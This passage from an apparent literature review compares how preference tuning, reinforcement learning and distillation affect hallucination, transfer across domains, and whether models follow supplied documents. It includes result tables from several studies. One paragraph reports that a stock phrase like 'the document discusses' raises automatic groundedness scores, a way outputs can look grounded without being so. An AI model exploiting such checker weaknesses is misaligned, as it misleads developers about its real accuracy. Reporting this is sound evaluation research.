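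Large models therefore have plenty of room to improve on topics outside the training data without learning new facts. Smaller models have less room because they store fewer facts. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models had not stored ranged from 23% for the version with 27 billion parameters to 85% for the version with 1 billion. Calderon and colleagues did not test preference training, so their results show that better recall is possible but don't show whether Mask-DPO achieved it. On the evidence so far, the better explanation for the gains from both kinds of training is that they change which answers a model selects. Online reinforcement learning makes right answers easier to produce, while training on preference pairs mainly makes models drop wrong ones.

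In the short-question experiments, Yang and colleagues trained separate models on easy, intermediate and very hard questions, using the same number of questions for each. Training on only the very hard questions, whose answers never appeared in 128 samples, achieved 83% of the gain from training on the full data, compared with 31% for the easy questions. This seems to contradict the finding that unfamiliar facts encourage hallucination, but the training methods differ. Reinforcement learning rewards a rare right answer only after the model has produced it, whereas a biography written from retrieved passages contains facts that the model may never have produced.

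### Preference tuning on one domain, tested on another

Research on other kinds of preference training gives some idea of which methods transfer best. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised fine-tuning and five preference methods. They tested transfer from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence.

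For the summaries, GPT-5-nano chose between Llama's answer and one written by a person, and the table shows how often it chose Llama's. The first three preference-trained models used only Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit posts | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| PPO (online, with a reward model) | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
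| GRPO (online, with a reward model) | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| DPO on news pairs made by a larger model | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO, an online method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, prevents this. But the three methods had similar win rates on news, between 58% and 60%. GRPO's gap between the two domains is small because it gained much less on Reddit posts. Based on these results, a developer who cares about both domains would choose DPO. The pattern also doesn't hold for OLMo, whose gap with only Reddit data was at most one point after DPO and 8.3 points after GRPO.

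Data from the new domain mattered more than the method. To create it without human labels, the researchers used a larger model's summaries of news articles as the chosen answers and the original summaries as the rejected ones. This raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. When the larger model summarized Reddit posts instead, the rate reached only 62.9%, so most of the benefit came from using news articles rather than from the larger model's better writing. A tenth of the data worked almost as well as all of it.

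Training on the larger model's summaries also made Llama's news summaries less varied. About 10% of them followed one template that begins "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% before. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding the almost identical phrase "the document discusses" raises the groundedness scores of several automatic checkers. A developer who tested such a model with one of those checkers could mistake a change of style for better grounding.

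The study measured overall quality and safety, not hallucination, and tested only one direction for each change of domain. The cooking questions also show that a judge can miss poor transfer. Models trained on engineering answers wrote about roasting a turkey in terms of heat and fat, and the judge rated them about as well as before. When the researchers asked the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the DPO model's win rate fell by 3.8 points.

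### Between documents and memory

Very few experiments directly test whether training on tasks with supplied documents helps models answer from memory, or the reverse. Those that do mostly check whether training on one makes the other worse.

Bi and colleagues found that Context-DPO roughly preserved accuracy without a document, and Si and colleagues found the same for CANOE. Learning to follow documents therefore did little damage to answers from memory, but brought no clear benefit either. The two skills also seem separate in models without this training, since GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions in the CANOE study correctly from memory but followed the altered passage only 47.5% of the time.

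*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports a more positive result from a related method. Its reward adds two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the reasoning. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from a source such as Wikipedia, and scores it +1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The trained models hallucinated less on general tests. Because the reward combines the two parts, the result does not establish that checking against evidence produced the gains on those tests.

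They also found harmful transfer. Models trained to reason, largely on problems with checkable answers, hallucinated more on three tests than similar models without that training. The researchers read 200 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 to questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly, and found that most of the errors came from false steps in the reasoning.

There is even less evidence on whether gains carry over from memory to documents. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on preference pairs about facts from memory and then measured how well it follows a supplied document. There is some reason to expect that such training would make the model worse at this, since *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* warns that training on questions a model can already answer teaches it to rely on memory.

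*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of harm with another training method, *on-policy distillation*, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. The task was to answer questions about scientific papers. For each test question, the researchers also made two altered copies of the paper: one in which they changed the one fact that determined the answer, and one in which they deleted it.

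| Qwen3-4B | Right on the original paper | Right on the altered paper | Keeps the old answer | Declines when the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Distillation on pairs of papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |

The fourth column covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original paper. An ordinary test would have shown only a gain of 3.4 points. The altered papers showed that the model had also become less responsive to the evidence. Kept answers rose by about 5 points where the untrained model, without seeing the paper, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and by about 20 points where it had the strongest.

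The last row shows a partial remedy. Xu and colleagues trained the model on both versions of each paper and rewarded it for preferring the answer that matched the version it was given. This kept most of the gain on the original papers and recovered about two thirds of the loss on the altered ones.

The same design would work for preference training. A researcher could train one model on preference pairs about facts from memory and another on pairs about documents, then ask both about the same new facts in four conditions: with no document, with a true document, with an altered document and with a document that lacks the answer. The questions, answer length and grader would stay the same, so any difference between conditions would come from the document.
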